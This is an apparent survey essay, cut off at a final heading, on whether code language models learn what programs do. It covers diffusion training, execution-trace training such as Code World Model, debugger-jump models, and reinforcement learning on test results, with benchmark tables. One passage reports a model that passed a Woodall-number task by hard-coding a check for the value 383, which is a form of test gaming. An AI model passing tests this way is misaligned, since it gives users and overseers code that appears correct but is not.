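Some researchers keep plain tokens but object to the order in which models write them. Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, point out that a function's body can determine which libraries the file should import at the top, but a left-to-right model has to write the imports first. The model then has to build on any bad early choice.

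Diffusion models for code write in a different order from next-token models. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all, and the model learns to restore them from whatever remains. To write a program, it starts with every position blank and fills in the blanks over several rounds, using the text on both sides. Masked-token models such as CodeBERT learned a similar task, but with only a small share of the tokens hidden, so they never learned to write a program from nothing.

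Maharaj and colleagues argue that this lets a model satisfy the grammar of the whole program at once, because a closing bracket can influence the opening one. It might also help with meaning, since a model that already has the line `assert count_above([3, 5, 5], 5) == 0` could choose `>` to agree with it, as in fill-in-the-middle training.

Random masking often hides the evidence as well as the answer. *Stable-DiffCoder* (Fan, Heng and colleagues, 2026) describes a text that sets `a` and `b` to 1 and 2 and gives their sum as 3, then sets them to 3 and 4 and gives their sum as 7. If the second pair of values is hidden along with the 7, the visible text suggests 3, but training pushes the model towards 7. The model then learns only which numbers tend to appear together, not how to add. If only the 7 is hidden, the visible text determines it, and many such examples can teach the model to add.

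The same is true of `count_above`. Suppose a model needs ten other tokens to work out the operator from the assertion. If a tenth of the tokens are hidden at random, all ten are visible about 35% of the time, since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. If half are hidden, all ten are visible about 0.1% of the time. Left-to-right training always shows the complete text before each token, so it gives a clear signal more reliably when the evidence comes before the token being predicted.

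Fan and colleagues tested this on a 2.5-billion-parameter model that was learning from new code. With the same computing budget, the model scored best on code benchmarks when it learned the new code by next-token prediction before switching to diffusion, and worst when it switched immediately. They therefore built Stable-DiffCoder from Seed-Coder, an existing next-token model, and trained it on another 1.3 trillion tokens. It predicts blocks of only four tokens, using all the text to their left.

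The Stable-DiffCoder paper reports that its model beats Seed-Coder on nearly every code benchmark and improves code editing and reasoning. This is the best evidence so far that diffusion can make a code model better as well as faster. It is weaker evidence that writing from left to right was the problem, because the model started with what next-token prediction had taught it and probably trained on more tokens in total than the finished Seed-Coder. It also still writes mostly from left to right, four tokens at a time, which makes it similar to a model trained with multi-token prediction.

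Results for other diffusion models are mixed. *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2025) found their performance promising but uneven, though they handled long inputs better than one left-to-right model of similar size. Maharaj and colleagues cite a comparison in which diffusion models with about 7 billion parameters were more accurate and more efficient than left-to-right models across six benchmarks. They also describe TreeDiff, which uses the syntax tree to guide masking, much as AST-T5 did.

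These benchmarks mostly score finished programs, so a higher pass rate could come from better planning, more training or a better grasp of what the code does. To find out whether diffusion helps models learn program meaning, researchers would need to test whether models use evidence that appears later in the code. For example, they could give a model `count_above` with its operator missing and an assertion below it, then change the expected result from 0 to 2 and see whether the model's choice changes from `>` to `>=`.

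## The view that models need to see programs run

None of these changes to training tasks, tokens or writing order gives a model a record of what happened when a program ran, and some researchers think this record is what the training data lacks. Gupta, Prasad and Panda (2026) write in *CodeAlchemy* that next-token prediction "provides sparse signal for semantics". From a line such as `x = foo(y)`, a model can learn where function calls usually go, but not which values `x` can take or which branches of `foo` run. Copet, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *CWM* that programmers know how each line changes the variables, but that developers of language models rarely try to teach models this before post-training.

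The proposed remedy is to run a very large number of programs, record what happens and train on the records, called traces. This is still next-token prediction, because traces are text. The remedy fits both earlier explanations of the problem. Traces would supply evidence of what programs do if bare code contains none, as Bender and Koller argue, and would make that evidence common if it is there but too rare to affect the loss much. Jin and Rinard's robot model and Wu and colleagues' variable-tracing model both learned some program meaning from text that included results, but their languages were tiny. Researchers still need to find out whether models learn to follow programs in real languages this way, and whether that makes them better at writing programs.

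### What earlier models had to predict

Researchers were training neural networks to imitate program execution well before code models existed. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) traces this work back to 2014. It describes a 2021 study in which Nye and colleagues trained transformers to write out the lines a Python function visits and the values it computes as it runs. These models predicted the function's output more accurately than models that had to give it directly.

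Four later projects differ mainly in how much of the execution the model has to predict. CodeExecutor (Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a small transformer that predicts complete traces line by line. Its developers made programs in bulk by making small changes to existing ones, and moved from easy traces to harder ones during training. TRACED (Ding, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2024) combines source code with quantised program states, in which broad categories replace exact values, and the model learns to predict these categories and the path that execution takes. SemCoder (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses "monologues" that describe in ordinary language how control moves through a function and how its variables change. CodeI/O (Junlong Li and colleagues, 2025) turns programs into questions about inputs and outputs, which the model answers after reasoning in words.

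Applied to `count_above` with the list `[3, 5, 5]` and a threshold of 5, the four tasks would look roughly like this:

| Project | What the model would have to produce |
|---|---|
| CodeExecutor | Every line that runs, with the values of `x` and `n` at each step |
| TRACED | That `n` ends in the category "zero", and that `n += 1` never runs |
| SemCoder | An explanation, such as that 5 is not greater than 5, so `n` stays at 0 |
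| CodeI/O | The output 0 from the input, or an input that gives 0, with reasoning |

Exact traces are the strictest of these targets, because a single wrong value counts as an error. Categories are easier to learn but lose detail, since a function that returned 2 and one that returned 3 could have the same label. Explanations in words are closer to what a model usually writes and can cover dull steps briefly, but they are harder to check, because a computer can easily verify the final answer but not every sentence before it.

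### Code World Model

Copet and colleagues at Meta used the exact-trace approach on a much larger scale in their Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion parameters. A world model predicts how an environment changes in response to an action. Here the environment is a running Python program, the actions are lines of code, and the state is the program's local variables.

The team first trained CWM on 8 trillion tokens of general text, about 30% of it code. They then trained it on another 5 trillion tokens in a stage they call mid-training. Of these, 30% were data about running programs, 40% were ordinary code, and 30% repeated the earlier mixture. Without that repeated mixture, the model got worse on standard tests. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning followed.

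Most of the traces come from over 120 million Python functions. The team generated inputs for them partly at random and partly by prompting another language model, ran the functions and recorded the variables at each line. They also traced a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions to programming contests, and the unit tests of more than 21,000 software environments built from public code repositories. They had another model retell about 75 million of the function traces in plain English and discarded any retelling that ended with the wrong output.

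For `count_above`, a trace in this format would contain the following, shown here in a simplified layout. The real format puts the variables in JSON, a standard notation for data, and separates the columns and rows with special markers.

```
event    variables before the line runs       line
call     xs: [3, 5, 5]  t: 5                  def count_above(xs, t):
line     xs: ..  t: ..                            n = 0
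line     xs: ..  t: ..  n: 0                      for x in xs:
line     xs: ..  t: ..  n: ..  x: 3                   if x > t:
line     xs: ..  t: ..  n: ..  x: ..              for x in xs:
line     xs: ..  t: ..  n: ..  x: 5                   if x > t:
line     xs: ..  t: ..  n: ..  x: ..              for x in xs:
line     xs: ..  t: ..  n: ..  x: ..                  if x > t:
line     xs: ..  t: ..  n: ..  x: ..              for x in xs:
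line     xs: ..  t: ..  n: ..  x: ..              return n
return                                            return n        result: 0
```

Two dots mean that a value hasn't changed since the previous row. This keeps traces short, but the model sometimes has to look back for a value. When the loop reaches the second 5, `x` doesn't change, so the model has to find the 5 two rows earlier.

Knowing the difference between `>` and `>=` helps a model more in predicting the trace than in predicting the function itself. The text before the operator in a function often doesn't determine which operator comes next, but in the trace the earlier text does determine what follows. After the row in which `x` is first 5, the next line is `for x in xs:` if the operator is `>` and `n += 1` if it is `>=`. A model that doesn't know how `>` treats equal numbers can only guess which line comes next, and informative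 names don't help it much.

A trace also divides the work into small steps. To predict the 0 in `assert count_above([3, 5, 5], 5) == 0`, a model has to run the whole loop internally before it writes anything. In the trace, each row depends only on the earlier rows and one line of code.

### Traces against reasoning in words

Copet and colleagues tested CWM on CruxEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions. In its output-prediction task, the model gets a function and an input and must predict the output. They compared four ways of answering, before and after reinforcement learning.

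| How CWM answers | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the output directly | 67.8% | 66.6% |
| Uses the trace format but jumps straight to the return value | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Writes the full trace | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasons in words first | 83.3% | 94.3% |

Writing the full trace took an average of 497 tokens, compared with 1,164 for reasoning in words. Before reinforcement learning, the trace was also more accurate. Reinforcement learning then raised the accuracy of verbal reasoning by 11 points and left trace accuracy almost unchanged, probably because it rewarded solutions to maths and programming problems that the model reached by reasoning in words, and never rewarded traces.

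CWM did worse when it jumped to the return value than when it answered directly, although it had seen traces of over 120 million functions. It had been trained to move through a program one line at a time, and it needed to write down each state to benefit from that training.

When CWM does write the states down, they are mostly right. On CruxEval, 96.9% of the states it predicted and 96.5% of the lines exactly matched the real trace, and 88.0% of the final outputs were correct. If the errors in states were spread evenly, a trace with eleven states would have no errors only about 71% of the time, since $0.969^{11} \approx 0.71$. The errors therefore probably cluster in a minority of programs, where one mistake leads to others.

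Copet and colleagues give an example of how tracing a program and reasoning about it in words can each fail. One function inserts items into a list while looping over its positions. CWM traced every change correctly but lost track of the list when reasoning in words. Another function contains the line `i = max(sequence.index(value) - len(sequence) // 3, 0)`. The trace format allows only one step per line, so CWM had to do several operations at once, and it wrote 1 instead of 0. When reasoning in words, it broke the line into parts and got the right answer.

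Traces also can't record a program that never stops. The team built a test of 230 Python programs, half of which run forever on some input. CWM had to say whether each program always stops and, if not, give an input on which it doesn't. Without reasoning, CWM scored 37% and Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, scored 49%. Calling every program terminating would score 50%. With reasoning, both models scored 94%. Trace training gave CWM no visible advantage on this test.

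### Jumping ahead

Programmers using a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, seldom go through every line. They skip over function calls, or run to a chosen line and look at the variables there. Beck and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CWM, trained models to predict the result of such jumps. The training used CWM's function and repository traces with randomly sampled debugger commands, so the models had to skip varying amounts of the program. For `count_above`, the command to run until the function returns would take the model from the first row of the trace directly to the last.

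They fine-tuned CWM on 50 billion tokens of this data and trained 1.8-billion-parameter models on it from scratch. They then tested the models on CruxEval with single jumps.

| Model | Jump to the return value | Jump to the line that returns | Infer an input from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWM, fine-tuned on debugger data | 77.9% | 83.2% | 66.5% |
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, 150 billion tokens | 48.0% | 57.7% | 53.6% |

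The original CWM scored 58.1% on the jump to the return value, so a lack of practice caused much of its weakness. The scores in the middle column are higher because the prompt names the line on which the function returns, so the model doesn't have to find it. Even the better of these results is below the 87.7% that CWM reached by writing every step. Accuracy also fell steadily as the jump covered more of the program, and fell faster for the small model. Training can therefore teach a model to do several steps of execution internally, but the number it can do reliably is limited and probably grows with the model's size.

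The last column needs a looser test because many inputs can lead to the same output. For example, `count_above` returns 0 for both an empty list and `[3, 5, 5]` with a threshold of 5. Beck and colleagues therefore accepted any input that produces the right output when the function runs.

### Where predicted traces go wrong

*Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined CWM's failures in more detail. Given up to 8,000 tokens per trace, CWM predicted 85.0% of outputs correctly on CruxEval and 91.4% on 723 HumanEval test cases. On HumanEval, 4.1% of traces ran out of tokens before the program finished, and 4.5% ended with a wrong answer.

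Both benchmarks consist mostly of short functions, and the problem would be much worse with larger inputs. On CruxEval, a row of CWM's trace takes about 23 tokens, excluding its markers. Each element of the list in `count_above` adds at least two rows, so a list of about 170 elements would use 8,000 tokens. Python would process it almost instantly. A model could skip the routine steps, as Beck and colleagues' models do, but it would lose the accuracy that comes from writing out each state.

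Strings were a larger share of the failures than of the outputs. They made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the failures, and 17% of the outputs on HumanEval but 44% of the failures. To find out whether strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani tested CWM on nested function calls without loops or branches. With five levels of nesting, CWM got everything right for numbers, lists, sets and four other kinds of data. With string functions, it got 75% right at two levels and 25% at five.

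CWM averaged 95.3% accuracy on individual string functions. If each step in a chain of five were as reliable, about 79% of the chains would be correct, so something must make the steps harder in combination. Rahmani attributes this to the tokenizer. The separator `-.` is one token on its own, but in the string `a-.-.b` the tokenizer groups the same characters differently and that token never appears, so the model fails to find the separator when it has to split the string there. Every operation on a string can rearrange its tokens like this. The comparison with other kinds of data has weaknesses, since there were only ten test programs for each of them and strings can also get longer with each operation. But the explanation fits Li and colleagues' finding that changes to spacing can alter a model's answers.

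Rahmani also rewrote programs that CWM got wrong, splitting complicated expressions into several lines so that more intermediate values appeared in the trace. This raised the CruxEval score from 85.0% to 90.4%. The score could only go up, because Rahmani rewrote only the failures, but the result is consistent with the example of the overloaded `max` line. For nested string functions, the gain was between 3 and 5 points.

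CWM fails in a different way on long traces. In a test on programs of 8 to 128 lines, where each line shuffled the values of five variables, its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines. The model usually went wrong by writing down a command that was not the next line of the program, rather than by miscalculating the values, and every later state then followed from the wrong command. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step and CWM predicted only the variables, it was still 90% accurate at 128 lines.

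Beck and colleagues found the reverse in their debugger models, which predicted the next line reliably and made most of their mistakes in the values of variables. The tests probably explain the difference. The lines in Rahmani's programs look nearly identical, so it is easy to lose track of which one is running, but each line only moves a few values around. Ordinary functions have more distinctive lines, but their variables are harder to predict, especially many steps ahead at once. For `count_above`, the two kinds of error are hard to separate, because a wrong value for `x` can send the model to the wrong line.

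### Other languages and whole files

CWM's traces cover only Python and leave out global variables and effects outside the program, such as writing to a file. Beck and colleagues used the same traces, so their models have the same limits. They add that Python's way of turning objects into text becomes impractical for very large data structures, which are more common in real repositories than in isolated functions.

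Gupta and colleagues tried to cover more of the code that programmers write. They started from 4 million files in 14 languages and had a language model rewrite each one to run by itself and give the same result every time. The rewritten program also prints a message at 15 to 25 chosen points, for example when a function returns, a branch is taken or a running total passes some limit. Another prompt produced a script with several tests. They ran each program three times in isolation and discarded those with empty or inconsistent output. This left 1.3 million pairs of code and trace, which total 7.4 billion tokens and use more than 5,000 libraries.

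Unlike CWM's traces, these show selected events instead of every state. For `count_above`, such a program might print a message only when `n` changes, so with the example input it would print nothing from inside the loop. To predict that, the model would have to go through all three comparisons. Showing only selected events makes longer programs practical, but each prediction covers more steps, as in a debugger jump. The collection also leaves out programs that depend on unusual libraries or on anything unpredictable, and each example is a single file.

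Gupta and colleagues used similar data to make TraceEval, a test with 1,050 tasks in which the model has to predict all the messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model from 2025, got 5.6% of the tasks exactly right without tools. The score is low partly because the tasks were chosen to be hard and the scoring is strict. For each language, the researchers kept the 75 tasks on which three other models did worst, leaving out those that all three failed almost completely, and a trace of up to 300 lines counts as wrong if a single line differs. The same model scored 30.8 out of 100 on their other measure, which gives credit for matching pairs of neighbouring lines.

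### From simulating programs to writing them

On this view, a model that can follow a program should also write better programs, because it can tell what its own code will do. The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment by Copet and colleagues on smaller models with 8 billion parameters. They trained one model on 6 trillion tokens, then continued for another trillion with four mixtures, adding one kind of data at a time. The added data included pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a project, and agent sessions, which record a language model fixing bugs and adding features in real repositories, along with the computer's replies to its commands.

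| Mid-training data | CruxEval, outputs | CruxEval, inputs | Loss on correct fixes | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added data | 45.4% | 44.1% | 0.64 | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 0.55 | 18.6% |
| Pull requests and traces | 73.9% | 51.5% | 0.54 | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5% | 54.8% | 0.54 | 22.1% |

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from software projects, and a model succeeds if its changes fix the problem and pass the tests. Training on traces raised output prediction by 29 points but changed the SWE-bench score by only about one issue in 500. It also hardly changed the model's loss on the correct fixes. Training on agent sessions did raise the SWE-bench score, so CWM's strength at software engineering is better evidence for training on agent sessions than for training on traces.

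The experiment may have missed some benefits of traces. Fixing an issue in a large project also requires finding the right file and editing it in the right format, and failures at those steps could hide an improvement in the code itself. The ablation reported no scores for writing single functions. One of the team's main reasons for adding the traces early was to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, but the ablation stopped before that stage, so this benefit is untested.

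Gupta and colleagues report scores for writing functions. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of their synthetic data, once with traces in the mixture and once without.

| Test | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| TraceEval, overlap with the true trace | 12.10 | 0.75 |
| CruxEval, outputs | 40.8% | 38.5% |
| CruxEval, inputs | 37.7% | 37.8% |
| HumanEval | 40.2% | 42.7% |
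| MBPP | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| C++ problems | 40.9% | 37.6% |
| JavaScript problems | 55.8% | 55.9% |
| Java problems | 32.6% | 21.6% |
| Go problems | 53.6% | 17.8% |

Training on traces greatly improved trace prediction, but its effects on other tasks were mixed. The scores behind the large gains on Go and Java seem unstable. What appears to be the same model, trained on 200 billion tokens of developer tasks, is listed twice, with 23.0% on Java in one place and 0.0% in the other. MBPP is also a poor guide here. Some of its problems use unusual function names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, and the tests call those names, so a model that has learned tidier naming fails them. Training on one kind of rewritten code lowered the MBPP score to 5.6% for this reason, while raising the HumanEval score.

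Gupta and colleagues trained a model further on traces alone, and it reached the highest TraceEval score from any single type of data, 13.55. On CruxEval's output prediction it scored 31.6%, slightly less than the 33.4% of a model trained further on ten times as much ordinary code. Both tests measure how well a model predicts what a program does when it runs, so the gain didn't carry over even to a closely related test. CWM's traces helped much more on CruxEval, perhaps because most of them came from self-contained Python functions with generated inputs, much like CruxEval's problems. If so, part of the 29-point gain in Meta's experiment came from practice on one type of question, and the gain on less similar questions about behaviour would be smaller.

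Researchers disagree about what earlier studies found. Copet and colleagues cite two studies, one by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues and one by David Zhang and colleagues, as showing that traces improve both understanding and writing of code. Rahmani reads the same studies in nearly the opposite way, reporting that Armengol-Estapé's models could write long, accurate traces but gained little at writing code, and that Zhang's study found traces of human-written functions could make performance worse. Rahmani also cites two other studies with mixed results, which suggest that traces may be more useful when a model is answering a question than as training data.

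Some signs of transfer come from individual examples. Copet and colleagues gave CWM a few assertions about a function it could not see and asked it to trace a call. It produced the trace of a function that adds two numbers, as the assertions implied. With more prompting, it wrote the trace of a solution to a contest problem first and then extracted the program from the lines in the trace. Writing code by starting from behaviour would be natural for a model trained on traces, but the team did not measure how often it gives a correct program.

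A coding agent can also run the program, which is faster than predicting a trace and never wrong about the result. Simulation is most useful when the program can't be run, for example because it is unfinished or depends on an unavailable service, and Beck and colleagues want to use their models in such cases. Simulation could also help a model decide between `>` and `>=` before it has written anything to run. Reinforcement learning with test results also brings real execution into training, without needing traces.

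## The view that ordinary pre-training is a sufficient base

One view is that developers can leave pre-training as it is. On this view, a large enough model learns syntax and part of what programs do from ordinary text, and later training, mainly reinforcement learning on test results, teaches it the rest. This view opposes the case for changed training tasks, grammar tokens and execution traces, which is based on the idea that next-token prediction on ordinary text leaves out something important.

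### Errors at different model sizes

Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, tested next-token models with between 244 million and 137 billion parameters. They built the MBPP benchmark for these tests, and each of its problems has a short description and three assertions. The models had trained on 2.81 trillion tokens of web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Most of the code in this training text came from pages such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, which made up less than 1% of the text. For each problem, each model received a few solved examples and then wrote 80 programs.

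Even the smallest models wrote syntactically valid Python about 80% of the time, but many of the valid programs crashed, for instance because they combined values of incompatible types. Larger models produced far fewer syntax errors and crashes. More than 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran to the end and then failed an assertion. About 17% of its programs passed, so roughly half of all its programs ran without error and gave a wrong answer.

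These figures show a wide gap between valid form and correct behaviour, but not which the models learned first. They also give some support to the view that larger models will do better. The largest model solved 59.6% of the problems with at least one of its 80 programs, and this share rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, with no sign of levelling off.

The largest model was much worse at predicting what a program does. Austin and colleagues prompted it for the output of each problem's correct solution on one input, and varied what other information the prompt included.

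| What the model saw | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| The code | 16.4% |
| A description of the task, without the code | 17.6% |
| Two other inputs with their outputs, without the code | 27.2% |
| The code and the two examples | 28.8% |

No combination of description, program and examples scored higher than 28.8%. The model did slightly better with a short description than with the program, and adding the program to the two examples raised the score by only 1.6 points. Austin and colleagues concluded that the models were, in some sense, not really reading the code. Fine-tuning on such questions raised the score for the program alone to 20.8%.

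Output prediction has improved a lot since 2021. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, which has about a twentieth of the parameters of Austin's largest model. After training on worked solutions to maths and programming problems, it scored 48.5% on CruxEval's output questions. Adding about 80 million plain-language explanations of program runs raised its score to 75.5%. Code World Model reached 94.3% after reinforcement learning, when it could reason in words before answering. CruxEval and MBPP contain different programs, so the comparison with 2021 is rough. But much of the improvement came after pre-training, as this view predicts.

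### Rewards for behaviour

In reinforcement learning on test results, the model writes several programs for the same problem, a computer runs them, and each earns a reward, usually 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. A widely used method, GRPO, compares each program with the others in its group. If the $G$ programs earn rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$, program $i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_G)}$$

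Training then makes the tokens of positively scored programs more likely and those of negatively scored programs less likely, with limits that keep each step small.

Suppose a model asked for `count_above` writes eight programs that are identical except that four use `>` and four use `>=`, and one test checks the list `[3, 5, 5]` with a threshold of 5. The correct programs score +1 and the others −1. The text before the operator is the same in all eight, so the increases and decreases in those tokens' probabilities cancel out. The tokens after the operator are nearly certain in either version and hardly change. Training therefore changes almost only the choice between `>` and `>=`, while the operator is only one of 26 tokens in the next-token loss.

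The reward is also unaffected by parts of the text that don't change the result, so a program with unhelpful variable names gets the same reward as a tidy one. But the reward depends on the tests. If no test list contains an element equal to the threshold, all eight programs pass, every score is zero, and the model learns nothing about the operator. A model can also pass tests in ways nobody intended. Austin and colleagues asked their largest model for a function that recognises integers called Woodall numbers, and gave it three assertions, only one of which contained a Woodall number, 383. The model wrote a function that checked whether the input was 383.

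### Why rewards can succeed where prediction stalls

Training a model with prediction and training it with rewards can have very different effects, even when the model has seen the right method in its training text. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues studied this with a simple task in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). The input is a list of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. For example, the answer for 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 is −1.

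The training data mixed two kinds of text. The short kind gave the numbers and then their product, which is the answer. The long kind gave the numbers and then the running products, the last of which is the answer. For example, the numbers 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 have the running products 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. Going straight to the answer is very hard to learn when the number of inputs $d$ is large, because changing any single number flips the result, so knowing 49 numbers out of 50 doesn't help. Each step of the long solution is easy, since it only multiplies the previous product by the next number.

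With 50 numbers and long solutions in a quarter of the texts, a transformer trained by next-token prediction still answered at chance level after more than 12 million examples when it always chose the most probable token. It had learned the long method, but it hardly ever used it. Let $p$ be the share of long solutions. A long solution always starts by repeating the first number, and a short answer happens to equal the first number half the time, so the first token of the answer matches the first number with probability

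$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

Once the model has written that token, a long solution continues and a short one stops:

$$P(\text{continue}) = \frac{2p}{1+p}, \qquad P(\text{stop}) = \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

Stopping is more likely whenever $p$ is less than one third, so the model writes the first number, stops, and is right half the time. More training doesn't change this until the model learns the hard direct route, because these probabilities already match the text it is trained to predict.

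Reinforcement learning changes the proportions. In its simplest form, the model generates answers, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. Long answers are always right and short ones are right half the time, so after one round the share of long solutions is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Each round doubles the odds of a long answer, so one round raises a share of 25% to 40%, which is above the threshold of about one third. A model that started with long solutions in only 1% of its texts would need six rounds to pass the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after comparatively few examples, and the typical answer grew from one token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues proved the result for a simplified linear model, and their transformers showed the same threshold.

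The model learned to multiply step by step during pre-training, from a minority of the texts. The reward only made it use this method every time.

Ordinary text about code may have a similar mixture. The assertion `assert count_above([3, 5, 5], 5) == 0` resembles a short answer, and a tutorial that steps through the loop resembles a long one. If so, a model could know how to follow a loop and still guess the result, because most of its training text states results without showing the work. Tsilivis and colleagues did not test this on code, and their long solutions were always correct, unlike explanations on the web.

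### Reinforcement learning on code

Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, gave models up to three attempts at competitive programming problems. After each failed attempt, the model saw which public tests had failed and how. A separate set of hidden tests helped decide the final reward, partly so that the model couldn't earn it by copying expected outputs from the feedback. The reward for a response $a$, given the conversation $c$ so far, was

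$$R = r - \beta \log\frac{\pi(a \mid c)}{\rho(a \mid c)}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if the final program passes all the tests, −1 if it fails any, and −0.2 if the response contains no valid code. The second part penalizes moving away from the starting model, where $\pi$ and $\rho$ are the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to the response. The table shows the share of the 165 test problems that Llama 3.1 70B solved, using either three independent attempts or attempts with feedback.

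| Llama 3.1 70B | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.2% | 27.4% |
| After | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Feedback barely helped the model before this training and added about ten points afterwards. When Gehring and colleagues replaced the feedback with results from an unrelated problem, the trained models repaired far fewer of their programs, so they were using the feedback's content. But without feedback, the training improved the model by only four points and made an 8-billion-parameter model worse. These models mostly learned how to respond to the results of running a program, which is different from knowing the results in advance.

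Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CodeRL+*, measured the second ability directly by asking models for the final value of each variable in a program. Ordinary reinforcement learning on tests improved the answers by only 4%, so they added a reward for such answers. Whenever one of the model's own programs failed its tests, they asked the model for these values and set the reward to the share it got right. For a faulty `count_above` with `>=`, the model would have to report that `n` ends at 2. The table gives the average pass rate on three programming benchmarks and the accuracy on a separate test of output prediction.

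| Model and later training | Writing programs | Predicting outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| With rewards for tests | 60.9% | 66.0% |
| With rewards for tests and variables | 63.7% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.9% | 40.7% |
| With rewards for tests | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| With rewards for tests and variables | 42.1% | 40.9% |

For Qwen, the added reward raised output prediction by 19 points with no change to pre-training, which strongly supports the view that later training can supply this kind of knowledge. It improved program writing by only 2.8 points. With the added reward, Llama wrote far more correct programs than at the start but was no better at predicting outputs. The two abilities evidently don't have to improve together, so a higher pass rate doesn't prove that a model has become better at following programs.

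Later work has extended the rewards. *ExecVerify* (2026) rewards correct intermediate states as well as outputs, and asks the model to find an input that produces a given output. Maimon and colleagues rewarded correct output predictions, then had models write several solutions, predict what each would print on the example tests without running it, and submit the one whose predictions matched the most expected outputs. This raised the share of correct submissions by up to 5.5 percentage points.

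### What current systems do with code

The strongest current systems do work that would have seemed remote in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In 30 hours, it also wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced models that code better and use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

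Their immediate predecessors have more published scores. InfoQ (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it scored 67 on an index of coding agents, against 70 for Claude Fable 5.1. The Decoder reports that the earlier Fable 5 solved 80.3% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which come from real software projects, but scored 29.3% on FrontierCode, which applies production standards.

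These results show that a model pre-trained on next-token prediction can end up writing large programs that behave correctly, whatever that pre-training fails to teach. In 2021, the typical failure was a short function that ran but gave the wrong answer.

### How much credit pre-training deserves

The main objection is that success of this kind doesn't show what pre-training taught. Current systems work through a program step by step in writing before they answer, and they also run their code. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 inside Claude Code and Astra inside Codex, tools that let a model edit files and run commands. InfoQ describes a new Codex feature that lets the model search earlier test results during long tasks. A system that tries `>=`, sees a test fail and changes it to `>` can fix the bug without knowing beforehand how the two operators differ.

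These models have also had a lot of later training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together, and we can't tell from a score for the finished system how much each contributed. Pre-training hasn't always been ordinary either, since several current models also learned to predict more than one token ahead.

Supporters of ordinary pre-training can reply that it must have supplied something for later training to build on. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time. If each program a model writes has a 0.1% chance of passing, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a correct one, and the model will learn nothing from nearly every group. At 10%, more than half of the groups will contain one. Gehring and colleagues' reward also kept the model close to its starting point, so their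 method needed a good starting point.

Experiments support the reply. Tsilivis and colleagues trained small models to multiply numbers, again from a mixture of short answers and full working. For seven-digit numbers with working in only 10% of the texts, next-token prediction never taught the model the working, and reinforcement learning then failed too. For five-digit numbers, reinforcement learning succeeded if next-token training had made some progress. Mao and colleagues' results also fit the reply, since their two checkpoints were equally accurate before reinforcement learning but differed widely after it.

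However, the reply doesn't show that this knowledge is program meaning. A model could write a correct program 10% of the time because it remembers similar ones, and the reward would work just as well. The reply also doesn't show that ordinary pre-training is as good a base as any other. To test that, researchers would have to train two models of the same size, one on ordinary text and one with traces or a changed task, and then give both the same reinforcement learning.

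Maimon and colleagues came closest to this, although their models saw explanations of program runs in fine-tuning, not pre-training. They gave the same reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct output predictions, to models that had and had not seen the explanations. On programs written for LiveCodeBench's competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.4% with the explanations and 57.1% without them, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% and 75.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't erase the advantage of having seen the explanations. The advantage was smaller in the larger model, as one would expect if scale can make up for missing execution data, but we can't tell from two small models whether it would disappear in one a hundred times their size.

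## Whether current models follow a program's meaning, and which tasks depend on it

Because coding agents can run their programs, their success doesn't show whether a model can tell what code does by reading it. Researchers test that ability with cases in which familiar patterns suggest the wrong answer. They redefine operators, replace helpful names with useless or misleading ones, or ask whether two programs that look different behave the same.

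Almost all the models in the recent tests have had post-training, so the results describe the gap that remains in finished models, not what next-token prediction taught on its own. The base models that Austin and colleagues tested in 2021 predicted at most 28.8% of program outputs correctly, and the newer tests don't show how a current base model would do. Several of the newer tests compare direct answers with answers that follow written reasoning, and the reasoning makes a large difference.

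### Languages with altered rules

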